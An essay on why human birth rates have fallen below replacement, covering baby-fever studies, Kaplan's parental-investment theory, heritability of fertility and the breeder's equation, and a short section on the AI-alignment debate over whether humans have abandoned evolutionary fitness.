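Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, studied "baby fever", a strong physical and emotional desire to have a baby, in 337 students and 853 people recruited online. They asked how often people felt various desires. A statement from their university, Kansas State (*Ga ga for goo goo*, 2011), reported that women wanted a baby more often than they wanted sex, and that the reverse was true for men. The desire for a baby is therefore not just a form of sexual desire.

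Brase and Brase considered three explanations for baby fever, the wish to have a baby. Society may teach people, and women especially, that they ought to want children. The wish may be a by-product of tenderness, which any cute baby can arouse. Or it may be an adaptation that signals a good time to have a child. Three things predicted how much people wanted a baby: pleasant experiences such as cuddling one, unpleasant ones such as tantrums and nappies, and what they would have to give up in money, career and social life. Gary Brase said that the first two explanations got little support. But if the wish were a by-product of tenderness, cuddling babies would be expected to increase it, and it did. *Parenting motives*, a study of caregiving, also cites evidence that baby faces are more rewarding than adult faces even to people without children. And a questionnaire can't show that people with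 baby fever left more descendants in the ancestral environment.

The population researcher Anna Rotkirch favours the idea that baby fever is a signal about timing. *Think about it all the time* (Rotkirch, 2026) describes Finnish surveys that asked people aged 20 to 59 when they first felt baby fever. About one in seven said it was when they fell in love or were in a steady relationship, and about as many said it was when a friend or relative had a child. Most described no particular trigger, or said it began in their youth or while they were already trying to conceive. In an American experiment she cites, young adults who saw pleasant pictures of parents with children reported a stronger longing for a baby than a control group did.

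Far fewer Finns reported ever having had baby fever in 2023 than in 2007. Genes can't have changed noticeably in sixteen years, so the cause must be a change in people's lives or in how they answer surveys. The desire could still be evolved, because an evolved response also weakens when its triggers become rare. If holding a friend's baby makes people want one, a fall in births could lead to a further fall. Rotkirch notes that apparently nobody has measured how much contact with babies has declined in cities.

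Another Finnish study, by Venla Berg, David Lawson and Rotkirch, used national records of parents born between 1960 and 1980. People who had lost a parent or sibling had their first child earlier, and people who stood to lose more income by becoming parents had theirs later. Rotkirch sees the deaths as a possible sign that life may be short, which would once have made it wise not to wait. The deaths could also have led to earlier births because there were fewer relatives to help later, and the records can't separate these explanations.

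People want children for different reasons. *What do we need kids for?* distinguishes thirteen motives for having them, including enjoying the child, nurturance, social recognition, ensuring support and religious duty. Only one, "continuity", sounds much like wanting descendants. There is good evidence that many people desire children as such, but researchers don't know whether selection favoured that desire because of its own effects. And someone who wants a baby may be content with one or two, even if she could raise more.

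### How far births have fallen

The *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at the current rate for each age. The world's rate was almost 5 in 1950, according to IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put it at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. In rich countries, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. The world as a whole needs a rate nearer 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries.

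Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that global fertility has probably fallen below the replacement rate this year, for the first time in history. The United Nations expects this about two decades from now. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the two economists expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the United Nations expects it to reach 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

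Fertility in some countries is far below replacement. The American rate is at a record low of 1.6, according to Chamie's *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026). Taiwan's fell from 0.885 in 2024 to 0.695 in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026). If it stayed there, 100 Taiwanese women would have about 34 daughters and 11 granddaughters between them. South Korea's rate fell to a low of 0.72 in 2023, according to The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026). It recovered slightly to 0.8 in 2025, when births rose by 6.7 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026).

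Such recoveries often don't last. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examines 55 countries and territories whose fertility rates had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest level, but 32 of those have since dropped below 1.5 again.

Part of the earlier rise came from timing. When women postpone having children, the total fertility rate falls below the number they will eventually have. If every woman has two children, but the average age at birth rises by 0.1 years each year, the rate will be about 1.8 for as long as the postponement continues. But women are also having fewer children over their lifetimes. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, found that childlessness explains only 38 per cent of this decline in the advanced economies they studied. In many of these populations,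 even the women who became mothers had too few children on average to replace the population.

Contraception made this decline easier, but it can't be the whole cause. In *The Downside of Fertility* (2025), the economist Claudia Goldin points out that American births fell steeply in the nineteenth century, before modern methods existed. Her figures for white American women also show why births are an imperfect measure of reproductive success.

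| Year | Total fertility rate | Children surviving to age five |
|---|---|---|
| About 1870 | 4.55 | 3.41 |
| 1920 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| 1935 | 2.12 | 2.03 |

Births fell by 30 per cent between 1870 and 1920, but the number of surviving children fell by only 16 per cent. Parents who want three living children need fewer births when fewer children die. Much of the early decline in births therefore did little to reduce the number of descendants. Lower child mortality doesn't explain the decline after 1920, because nearly all children already survived by then.

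Goldin concludes that contraception alone never lowers births, because people also have to want fewer children, and that births can sometimes fall without it. But contraception also affects what people want. Reliable contraception let American women marry later, study longer and plan careers, and Goldin thinks these indirect effects reduced births more than the direct effect of preventing pregnancies. Bailey (2025), in *Economics of Childbearing*, likewise finds that economic models of American births work better when they include access to contraception and abortion.

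### Money and children

Selection depends on how many descendants people leave relative to others, so a fall in everyone's births does not by itself show that small families reduce fitness. Within many pre-industrial societies, richer and more powerful men had more children. This relationship is weaker in modern societies and has reversed in some, a problem Vining raised in 1986.

Men and women differ in a way the averages don't show. Liu and Lummaa (2013) cite research showing that low-status men were more likely never to marry in Sweden, Britain, the United States, South Africa and several Latin American countries. The same was true in nineteenth-century Sweden, as births there began to decline. Nettle and Pollet (2008) found that among British people born in 1958, men with higher incomes were less likely to be childless, while women with higher incomes were more likely to be. Status still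 seems to help men find a partner, as it presumably did in the ancestral environment. The years in which a woman could build a career often overlap with those in which she could have children.

Concern for status is therefore still partly linked to reproduction, but the tendency of richer couples to raise more children has largely disappeared.

### Do small families pay off later?

A couple who have two children instead of four can spend more on each. If the two do well, they might have more children of their own, or pass on wealth that lets later generations have more. Several mathematical models show that a small family could in this way leave more descendants in the long run. A simple calculation shows how large the benefit has to be. If a couple have *n* children and each of those has *r*, they have

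n × r

grandchildren. For two children to produce more grandchildren than four, each of the two has to have more than twice as many children as each of the four would have had. The advantage could also come later, but it has to be that large eventually.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this idea with unusually good records. They used parish archives and national registers to follow everyone born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, along with their descendants, until the end of 2009. The 13,672 people in the final sample had 1.7 children on average, compared with 3.2 for their parents.

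Growing up in a small family was good for people's social position. Compared with people from families of one or two children, those from families of seven or more had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower, and were much less likely to go to university. These comparisons adjust for the parents' social class, which made an even larger difference. The benefits were greatest when the parents were well off, perhaps because the state paid for basic schooling and only richer parents could add private tuition.

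These benefits lasted for generations but became smaller. Parental family size explained 2 per cent of the variation in education among the cohort, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

Small families had no such benefit for reproduction. Beyond the first generation, descendants of small families were no more likely to survive to 16, marry by 40 or have more children. Children from large families died somewhat more often, but not nearly often enough to offset their greater number.

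Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. They worked out how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, multiplied this by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from that person, and added up the results. Suppose a woman has one living child who can expect 0.4 more children, and three grandchildren who can expect 1.6 each. Her score is (½ × 0.4) + 3 × (¼ × 1.6) = 1.4. In Uppsala the score rose in a straight line with the number of children people had. The line did not flatten or turn down among people with the most children, as it would have if a medium-sized family were best. The correlation between the number of children and the score was 0.84.

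Counting great-grandchildren would have given a misleading comparison between social classes. People from unskilled working families had fewer grandchildren than those from the highest class but more great-grandchildren by 2009. Goodman and colleagues attribute this to the poorer families having children younger, so that their great-grandchildren were born sooner. Having children younger helps a lineage only if it is growing. If each generation is 85 per cent as large as the last, a lineage with a generation every 25 years will shrink to 38 per cent of its size in 150 years, while one with a generation every 30 years will shrink to 44 per cent.

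The study can't show what would have happened if the same couples had had more children. Parents may pass on a liking for large families, which would raise their children's fertility and hide some of the harm from crowding. The study also covers only one region of a country with a generous welfare state and no famine or invasion during the period. Wealth might matter much more to a family's survival in a catastrophe.

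The adaptive explanation requires people with small families to end up with more descendants, but in Uppsala they had fewer. Studies in other rich countries have found the same, and Lawson and Chen consider the matter settled in *When parental care hurts* (2025). That may be slightly too confident, because researchers have followed so few generations, but the models require a large benefit and nobody has found one. If the differences in family size are partly inherited, selection may eventually favour larger families.

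### How parents came to invest too much

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed in 1996 that small families result from feelings that used to increase fitness. In his account, people evolved to pursue wealth and status for themselves and their children, and to adjust the number of children they have to what each child needs. They notice, not necessarily consciously, how much a child would gain from more care and training.

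In a society that lives by hunting or simple farming, the gains from investing more in each child soon level off. A child needs food and protection, but beyond a certain point more care does little against disease or bad luck, and parents do better to have another child. In a modern economy, the gains can increase with investment, because employers pay more for skill and each stage of education prepares a child for another that may raise earnings even more. Parents respond as they evolved to do, by investing more in each child and having fewer. But almost every child now survives, and few people are too poor to have children, so the extra investment no longer produces extra grandchildren.

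The same rule can have opposite results, as an invented example shows. Parents have 12 units to spend and choose the family size that gives their children the highest total income.

| Children | Spent on each | Total income, subsistence economy | Total income, skilled economy | Grandchildren in the skilled economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 6 |
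| 2 | 6 | 2 × 4.5 = 9 | 2 × 7 = 14 | 4 |

In the subsistence economy the parents have six children. If people there can raise children in proportion to their income, six is also the number that gives the most grandchildren. In the skilled economy the same parents have two children. Everyone there has two children whatever their income, so these parents have four grandchildren when they could have had twelve by having six children.

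Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, turns a similar idea into a formal model. Parents choose how many children to have, *b*, and what share of each child's life to spend on education, *p*. Let *L* be life expectancy and E = exp(βpL) − 1, which is zero without schooling and grows faster and faster with more of it. The children's total output is

b(1 − p)L(1 + αE),

and the parents' budget requires b(L + cE) ≤ 1. Here α is the return to education, *c* is its price and β is how steeply both rise. By differentiating at *p* = 0, one can show that having some schooling beats having none, at the latest, when

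αβL > 1 + βc.

Longer lives, higher returns to education and cheaper schools all make parents more likely to pay for their children's education. Once they start paying, *b* falls below the level that longer lives alone would require. If parents cared only about the number of offspring, they would never pay for education.

Itao compares the model with data from 237 countries and territories since 1800. Until about 1950, birth rates fell roughly in proportion to the rise in life expectancy, which keeps population growth steady. Since then they have fallen much faster. A rise in life expectancy from 60 to 72 used to go with a 17 per cent fall in the birth rate and now goes with a fall of about half. This is consistent with education playing a growing role, but many other things changed after 1950. The model also assumes that parents want productive children, so it can't be evidence that they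 do.

Lawson and Chen extend Kaplan's account. In eleven rich countries, mothers' daily time on active childcare rose from 54 minutes in 1965 to 104 in 2012, and fathers' from 16 to 59, although families had become smaller. Lawson and Chen attribute the increase to lower child mortality, a greater need for skills, larger inheritances and less help from relatives. They argue that some parents now do so much that they harm the child. Such "overparenting" includes settling a child's quarrels, removing every risk and telephoning a grown-up child's professors or employer. Children normally learn to cope by facing gradually harder problems, but these parents solve the problems for them.

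Reviews link overparenting with anxiety, depression and low confidence in the child. But most of this evidence is correlational, and anxious children may well cause their parents to intervene more. The definition of overparenting also includes a potential for harm, so the link is partly a matter of definition. Lawson and Chen predict that overparented children will have fewer children, which few studies have examined. If they are right, the urge to help one's children succeed can make them less successful and also reduce the parents' fitness.

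### Economic and cultural explanations

Economists have long used a trade-off much like Kaplan's, between the "quantity" and "quality" of children. They usually assume that parents want successful children, whereas Kaplan explains why they would. Evidence that parents make this trade-off therefore supports both accounts and can't be used to choose between them.

Goldin thinks it leaves out the fact that two people have to agree. A woman with a degree can earn a high wage *W*, but if she has a child and the father turns out not to do his share, she has to take a job at the lower wage *w*. If *p* is the proportion of men who are dependable, the expected loss from having a child is

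(1 − p)(W − w).

With wages of 60,000 and 30,000, this comes to 15,000 a year if half of men are dependable and 3,000 if nine in ten are. Goldin argues that births fell furthest in countries such as South Korea, where the economy grew so fast that women's opportunities changed before men's habits did.

Some evidence suggests that time and money do affect how many children people have. *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) found that American women aged 20 to 39 would plan 0.15 more children on average if they gained the option of working from home. Actual births also rose more in occupations and states where remote jobs became more common. But the effect is much too small to bring American fertility back to replacement level.

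Other researchers put more weight on what people value. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* concludes that short-term changes in income and prices can't explain the decline, and attributes it to "shifting priorities" among adults, for whom parenthood has become less important. Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026), in *Falling Fertility*, found that the largest contributor to a recent fall in the number of children people intend to have was a decline in the belief that a man or woman needs children to lead a fulfilled life.

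Beliefs like this can spread by imitation even if they reduce fitness. Many young adults now learn what a good life looks like from strangers online, who, Rotkirch remarks, have no stake in whether they start a family. Rotkirch has met young mothers who were surprised that a photograph of their baby got fewer "likes" than one of a holiday. Concern for status once helped people to have children, but it can discourage them from doing so if their peers admire something else.

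If Kaplan is right, births should fall where the rewards for skill rise, and parents should spend more on each child. If people instead care less about parenthood, births could fall without parents spending more on each child. The growth in childcare time supports Kaplan's explanation, though parents with fewer children would have more time for each in any case. Researchers could test this better by measuring births and care before and after a reform that changes the price of education or how much it raises pay. Lawson and Chen complain that studies of the trade-off rarely measure care.

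Kaplan's account explains why parents stop at one or two children better than it explains why some people have none. Geruso and Spears's figures therefore suggest that his account could explain much of the decline, but that a substantial part has other causes, such as the difficulty of finding a partner.

Two facts fit Kaplan's account less well. In Uppsala, well-off families gained most from having few children, so one would expect the rich to limit their families most. Yet Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick report that births have recently fallen most in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling. These women may hope for the same rewards from schooling, or they may be adopting a smaller ideal family whether or not it brings those rewards. The second fact is that Israel's fertility rate has stayed around three for thirty years, largely because ultra-Orthodox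 Jews have so many children. Israel's modern labour market rewards skill as highly as most, so those rewards can't be enough to produce small families where a community values large ones.

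## How large the departure from fitness is, and whether selection will close it

Whether people have moved far from fitness depends on the comparison. They have done extremely well in numbers, with more than eight billion alive today compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, their closest living relatives.

The departure from fitness looks smaller when births are compared with the replacement rate. Aitken (2024), in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, estimates that Neolithic women had four to six children on average, and that at least half of those children died before they could have children of their own. That leaves two or three who grew up, and probably nearer two, since human numbers stayed fairly stable for most of prehistory. The world's fertility rate is now about 2.25, and nearly all children survive. The average woman today therefore leaves about as many grown children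 as the average woman did then, though the average woman in Taiwan leaves only a third as many as replacement requires.

People who tried could now raise more children than they could in the past. The Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, once averaged about ten children per family without contraception, and with modern medicine almost all the children in a family that size would grow up. A man can father far more by donating sperm. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating after he had fathered at least 550 children. A commenter in the online discussion *Some humans are fitness maximizers* suggests that a man who wanted to maximise his fitness would meet or fake the donor criteria and use a dozen false identities.

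Not everyone could do this at once. Every child has one mother and one father, so even if all men donated as often as they could, the average man would have no more children than the average woman.

| Comparison | Today | Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people against number of chimpanzees | Over 8 billion | A few hundred thousand | More than 10,000 times as many |
| Births per woman against replacement, world | 2.25 | About 2.2 | About equal |
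| Births per woman against replacement, Taiwan | 0.695 | About 2.1 | A third |
| Births per woman against the Hutterites | 2.25 | About 10 | Less than a quarter |
| Children of an average man against those of the Dutch donor | About 2 | At least 550 | Less than half a per cent |

### Have humans abandoned fitness?

Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued about this since 2022, because they disagree about whether evolution is a guide to how training shapes the goals of AI systems. Their arguments can also be judged as claims about humans alone.

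Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that people pursue things like sex, fame and power, which are messy proxies for fitness at best. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. If people wanted above all to spread their genes, they would be paying the banks. Most tyrants also never tried to have thousands of children, although they had the power to. (A few rulers came closer. Moulay Ismail of Morocco reportedly had more than 800, but a man may keep a large harem for reasons other than descendants.)

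In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges by results. He argues that if intelligence made animals abandon reproduction, we would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped having children. Nobody has found any, and humans have multiplied more than any other great ape. This is weak evidence about the future, because only one species is known to have reached this stage, and it has had the contraceptive pill for little more than two generations. Most of the growth in human numbers also came from falling death rates, which are little guide to how many children people have once they can easily choose.

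Cannell's critics raise a more basic objection, in line with Williams's account of selection, that genes spread by outcompeting their rivals within a population, whatever happens to its size. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more children than non-carriers, but also harms everyone around them, so that once everyone carries it, people have 30 per cent fewer children than before. The gene will still spread, because carriers always have more children than non-carriers. If the population was stable before the gene appeared, it will end up shrinking by 30 per cent a generation.

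Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, and that a gene that destroys its species disappears with it. That is true, but species replace one another far more slowly than individuals do, so this kind of selection is usually much weaker and can't have done much to shape hunger or lust.

A looser argument that humans are an evolutionary success does not involve genes. On this view, selection favours whatever lasts, including ideas, tools and rocks, and humanity may last a very long time if it spreads to other planets. But that standard would also make a mountain a success, and it has little to do with the process that gave people their feelings.

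Separating outcomes from motives resolves much of the disagreement. Cannell accepts that evolution didn't make people who simply aim at fitness. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, claims only that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value, which could be true of a population of any size. The same desires can explain both population growth and falling births, since people used medicine to keep their children alive and contraception to have fewer of them.

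The most useful way to judge what people are after is to compare their reproduction with what they could achieve if they tried, and by that measure the departure from fitness is very large. What selection will do next depends on how people's families compare with those of others alive at the same time.

### How selection acts on family size

Natural selection doesn't require deaths. If some people have no children and others have four, and genes contribute to the difference, the genes of the second group become more common. In *We are not the boss of natural selection. It is unpwnable*, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth rejected the broadcaster David Attenborough's claim that humans had halted natural selection because they could now rear nearly all their babies.

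Animal breeders predict the effect of such differences with a short formula, the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

*R* is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. *S*, the selection differential, is the average for the parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus the average for the whole population. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences. A heritability of 0.3 for family size means that 30 per cent of the variation within a particular population, at a particular time, is associated with genetic differences, not that genes decide 30 per cent of anyone's family size.

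As an illustration, take 100 women of whom 20 have no children, 30 have one, 30 have two and 20 have three. They have 150 children, an average of 1.5. But 60 of those children come from families of three and only 30 from families of one, so the average child comes from a family of

(30 × 1 + 60 × 2 + 60 × 3) / 150 = 2.2.

*S* is therefore 0.7. With a heritability of 0.3, *R* is 0.21, and the next generation will average 1.71 children if nothing else changes. At that pace the population would return to replacement in about three generations.

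*S* equals the variance in family size divided by its mean. If every couple had two children, *S* would be zero and selection on family size would stop, however heritable the trait was.

The heritability of fertility is harder to estimate. Most estimates come from comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary. Collins and Page (2018) review such studies in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* and put the usual range in modern populations at 0.2 to 0.4. Among Danish women, heritability was close to zero before the demographic transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

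Selection tends to use up genetic variation in a trait this close to fitness, because the variants that reduce births disappear. Collins and Page suggest that the trait is still heritable because modern life gave old variation a new effect on how many children people have. A gene that slightly affects how much someone likes babies, or how careful they are, may have had little effect on births when couples had few ways to prevent them, and a larger one once couples could choose.

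Studies that measure DNA directly give lower estimates of heritability. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2015) found that common genetic variants explained about 10 per cent of the variation in how many children women had. A heritability of 0.1 would cut the gain in the illustration from 0.21 to 0.07 children per generation. The true heritability is probably higher, because this method misses rare variants.

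### Will birth rates recover?

Collins and Page added the breeder's equation to the United Nations' population model, with a heritability of 0.3 and 30 years to a generation. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so *S* is always one child and fertility rises by 0.3 per generation, or 0.05 every five years. Europe's fertility rate was about 1.6 in the early 2010s. Seventeen five-year steps add 0.85, which makes 2.45 by the end of the century, and their full model gives 2.46. The United Nations' own method gave 1.83. For the world, they projected a fertility rate of 2.21 and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion without heritability.

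The Poisson assumption probably makes selection look too strong in countries where many couples stop at two. A bigger problem is that the world's fertility rate had fallen to 2.25 by 2024. In about a decade, it fell nearly as far as the model projected it would by 2100. This shows how small the effect of selection is next to other changes. Taiwan's rate fell by 0.19 in a single year, almost as much as selection would add in a generation in the illustration. The global decline doesn't show that heritability is zero, and the United Nations' forecasts from those years were too high as well. Collins and Page had warned that their forecast assumed no new shocks or lifestyles that would reduce births.

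Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled such lifestyles in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. As Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, people in the model inherit their parents' preference for a small or a large family, but can only adopt a lifestyle they have seen someone else lead. At the start, 80 per cent would prefer a small family but have a large one because everyone around them does. Once a few people adopt a new lifestyle, it spreads quickly and births collapse. The minority who still prefer large families then have more children than the rest in every generation, so births rise again.

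The recovery fails if new lifestyles keep appearing, because people who were unmoved by the first alternative to a large family may be attracted by the second. Collins and Page think people may be running out of new alternatives, since women in rich countries already have careers and almost complete control over births. That was a reasonable guess in 2018, but births have kept falling since.

Another, simpler reason large families may not take over is that many of their children don't have large families themselves. Suppose women in a high-fertility community have 1.5 daughters each, and 60 per cent of the daughters stay and live as their mothers did. Each woman then has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 daughters who live as she did. If nobody joins from outside, the community shrinks by 10 per cent a generation, and if everyone else is below replacement, the whole population eventually shrinks too.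 Women from large families would still have more children than average, so that correlation is not enough to predict a recovery.

Measured correlations between the family sizes of parents and children are small. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a study of the British upper classes in the nineteenth century, in which the highest correlation between mothers and daughters was 0.21. At that level, a mother's family size would account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in her daughter's. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born some 35 years earlier. Communities with large families are also having fewer children than before. Health surveys in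 48 mostly developing countries show that in all but two, women born later had fewer children by the age of 30.

The argument about leavers is stronger against cultural selection than against genetic selection. A woman who leaves a strict religious community and has one child has dropped its customs, but she keeps any genes that incline her towards a larger family and passes on half of them. Those genes would go on spreading in the wider population if the environment stayed the same for long enough. A recovery driven by genes is therefore likely in the very long run, but only with a stability that has been absent for the past two centuries.

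### What genetic studies find

*Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (Mathieson et al., 2023) compared the DNA of 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions linked to childlessness or number of children. Many of them affect fertility, for example through the timing of puberty and menopause, sex hormones, or endometriosis, a disease that can cause infertility. One variant, near genes that help the body make certain fatty acids, has been under selection for thousands of years and still is.

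In Britain, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found that selection was stronger among people with less money and schooling, and that it reversed direction among those who became parents late. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) summarises this work and adds records for Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Women with only primary education had 2.14 children on average, and women with higher education had 1.74. Men with only primary education had 1.64, and men with higher education had 1.98, although the registers miss some fathers, probably the less educated ones most often. Because men and women share nearly all their genes, selection in opposite directions in the two sexes partly cancels out.

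The Estonian records also show behaviour moving against selection. At every level of education, mothers who had their first child earlier had more children. Yet among women with higher education, the average age at first birth rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. Genes can't change fast enough to explain that rise in eleven years. The end of the Soviet Union, where having a child had helped couples get a flat, evidently mattered far more.

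Selection can increase births without improving people's lives. UPF's *The evolutionary cost of fertility explains why disease-related genetic variants persist* (2026) reports that selection has favoured variants that raise fertility even though they also raise the risk of disease and shorten life.

Aitken fears that the capacity to have children may decline. Couples who want two children can usually have them even if they conceive slowly, and fertility treatment helps many who could not otherwise conceive, so selection against infertility weakens. Selection for *wanting* children could strengthen at the same time. This decline in capacity is still a hypothesis, and starting families late may counteract it, because couples who wait until their late thirties need to conceive quickly.

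### Rapid evolution and built environments

Some biologists think the contrast between evolved feelings and modern life is overdrawn. In *Paleofantasy* (2013), Marlene Zuk argues that humans were never perfectly suited to any one way of life. They have always had a mix of older and newer traits, some of which evolved quickly, such as Tibetans' ability to live at high altitude. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) found apparent genetic change within 140 years on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec. Church records show that the age at which women had their first child fell from about 26 to 22 over that period, and the team concluded that most of the change was genetic.

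Zuk is right that there was no golden age, but the argument from mismatch doesn't need one. Tooby and Cosmides define the ancestral environment separately for each trait, so a liking for sweetness can be out of date even if adult milk-drinking is not. Even rapid evolution takes generations. The women of Île aux Coudres were under steady pressure in the same direction for that long, in a small community whose way of life changed slowly. Modern couples have had reliable contraception for only about sixty years, and the other influences on family size have kept changing.

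Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown (2006) make a different objection. Animals alter their own surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams, and biologists call this *niche construction*. Humans do it more than any other species. They heat their houses and irrigate their fields, so they can live almost anywhere without evolving new adaptations to cold or drought. Laland and Brown infer that people are better suited to their environment than evolutionary psychologists tend to assume, and they cite human population growth as evidence.

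The objection holds for much of everyday life, and it usefully corrects a literature that is mostly about failures. But people build things to satisfy their desires, not to increase their fitness. A heated house does both, because people dislike being cold and cold kills babies. Contraception and diet soda are also human inventions, but they only satisfy desires. Niche construction therefore narrows the gap between feelings and fitness in some places and widens it in others, and the result depends more on people's desires the more control they have over their surroundings.

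### Wanting children and wanting fitness

Even if selection eventually raises birth rates, and people a thousand years from now have five children each, they would not necessarily want fitness, or even want children much more than people do now. Collins and Page treat family size as the result of many traits, including a liking for children, conscientiousness, the ability to attract a partner and physical fertility, so selection could increase births by, for example, making people careless with contraception.

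Even a much stronger desire for children would not be a desire for copies of genes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, prevents every disease and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would come to accept it if it were safe and cheap, although it would end their genetic line. Nobody can test this prediction, and many couples today go through expensive fertility treatment to have a child who is genetically theirs. But those couples usually stop at one or two children, fewer than a fitness-maximiser would have.

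Cannell thinks some people already consciously pursue something like fitness, and points to the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. Cannell argues that the genes of such people would become more common if other motives failed too often. This is possible, and one obstacle matters less now that people can learn genetics at school: the difficulty of building knowledge about reproduction into a brain, which Samuelson and Swinkels described.

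A desire for genetic success would spread only if people who had it left more descendants than people who simply loved having children. The two desires lead to much the same behaviour most of the time. They differ mainly where someone can have genetic children without raising them, as a sperm donor can, and many countries and clinics limit how many families may use one donor. As long as those limits last, the two desires will lead to similar numbers of descendants, and selection is more likely to favour a desire for large families, which is a better proxy for fitness. That desire could also stop increasing fitness if a new invention satisfied it without a birth.

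## Whether reproduction is a goal that people have or should serve

Few people want to copy their genes as an end in itself, yet biologists often write as if everyone did. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, quotes a typical example from a 1992 book by the biologist Derek Roff: "The primary goal of any organism is to reproduce." Roff was not making a claim about what organisms consciously want. But if reproduction is the goal of every organism, people who choose to have no children might seem to be failing at it.

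### Three meanings of "goal"

Freshwater plankton swim up and down each day. If an experimenter changes the lighting, they move until the light is about as strong as it was before. That brightness is therefore a *regulated outcome*, one that an organism's behaviour tends to restore after a disturbance. The brightness itself probably does the plankton little good. Okasha thinks the behaviour more likely evolved because it keeps them away from predators, which would make avoiding predators its selected effect. The behaviour can have both a regulated outcome and a selected effect even if the plankton don't want anything.

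An *endorsed end* is something a person would still accept as a reason for acting after thinking about it. People don't endorse every outcome that their bodies regulate. When the patients in Wilding's trial stopped taking semaglutide, their appetites helped push their weight back towards its old level, although most of them didn't want to regain it.

Hunger, lust and parental love clearly evolved in part because they led people to reproduce. We can test whether people also regulate how much they reproduce by looking at how they respond to a disturbance, such as a change in child mortality. Parents tend to have fewer births when more of their children survive, and couples who have as many children as they want usually take steps not to have another. So people do regulate the size of their families, and many aim for two children. If they were trying to have as many descendants as possible,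 they would have used the fall in child mortality to raise as many extra children as they could.

As for endorsed ends, many people endorse having children, some care about continuing a family line, and others want neither.

### Richer's criticism of Tegmark

Richer accuses Tegmark of confusing the goals an organism has with the end points that scientists use to describe what happens. One of Tegmark's examples is a ray of light that bends as it enters water. Physicists can calculate its path by assuming that it takes the quickest route, and a lifeguard who runs along the beach before swimming out to someone in trouble takes a route of the same shape. Richer replies that the lifeguard has a goal and could have had a different one, such as getting exercise, in which case she might take a slower route. The light's "goal" is only a convenient description in the physicist's mind. Richer also describes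 a swift that is chasing insects when someone shoots it. The ground is the end point of the dead bird's fall, but not a goal in the way that catching insects was.

Richer calls this an error of logic, which is a little unfair, because Tegmark defines goal-oriented behaviour broadly, as behaviour that is easier to explain by its effects than by its causes, and light fits that definition. But he also uses the word "goal" to discuss what people want, and this causes confusion. Amadae (2021), in *Life as Algorithm*, quotes his remark that "evolved entities all have the same ultimate goal (replication)", which comes two pages after he denies that human behaviour has a single well-defined goal. Since humans are evolved entities, the two statements are compatible only if "goal" means a selected effect in the remark about replication and a regulated outcome or an endorsed end in the denial.

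This correction does not affect the first five steps of Tegmark's argument, from selection to people's loyalty to their feelings, because none of them requires anyone to have replication as a goal.

The conclusion is harder to defend, because an organism can have a clear goal, like the imagined creature that cared only about sweetness, and still fail to produce the effect its traits were selected for. So the fact that people have fewer children than they could doesn't show whether they are pursuing one thing, several things or nothing definite.

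### Whether an organism has a single purpose

Biologists who call reproduction an organism's goal usually mean it as a metaphor. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as if it were an agent only when it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they all contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. A single trait can have a function whatever the other traits do, but a goal belongs to the whole animal, and if its traits work against one another, there may be no one thing that the animal as a whole is "trying" to do. Similarly, if a person's aims conflict badly enough, we can no longer say what she is trying to achieve.

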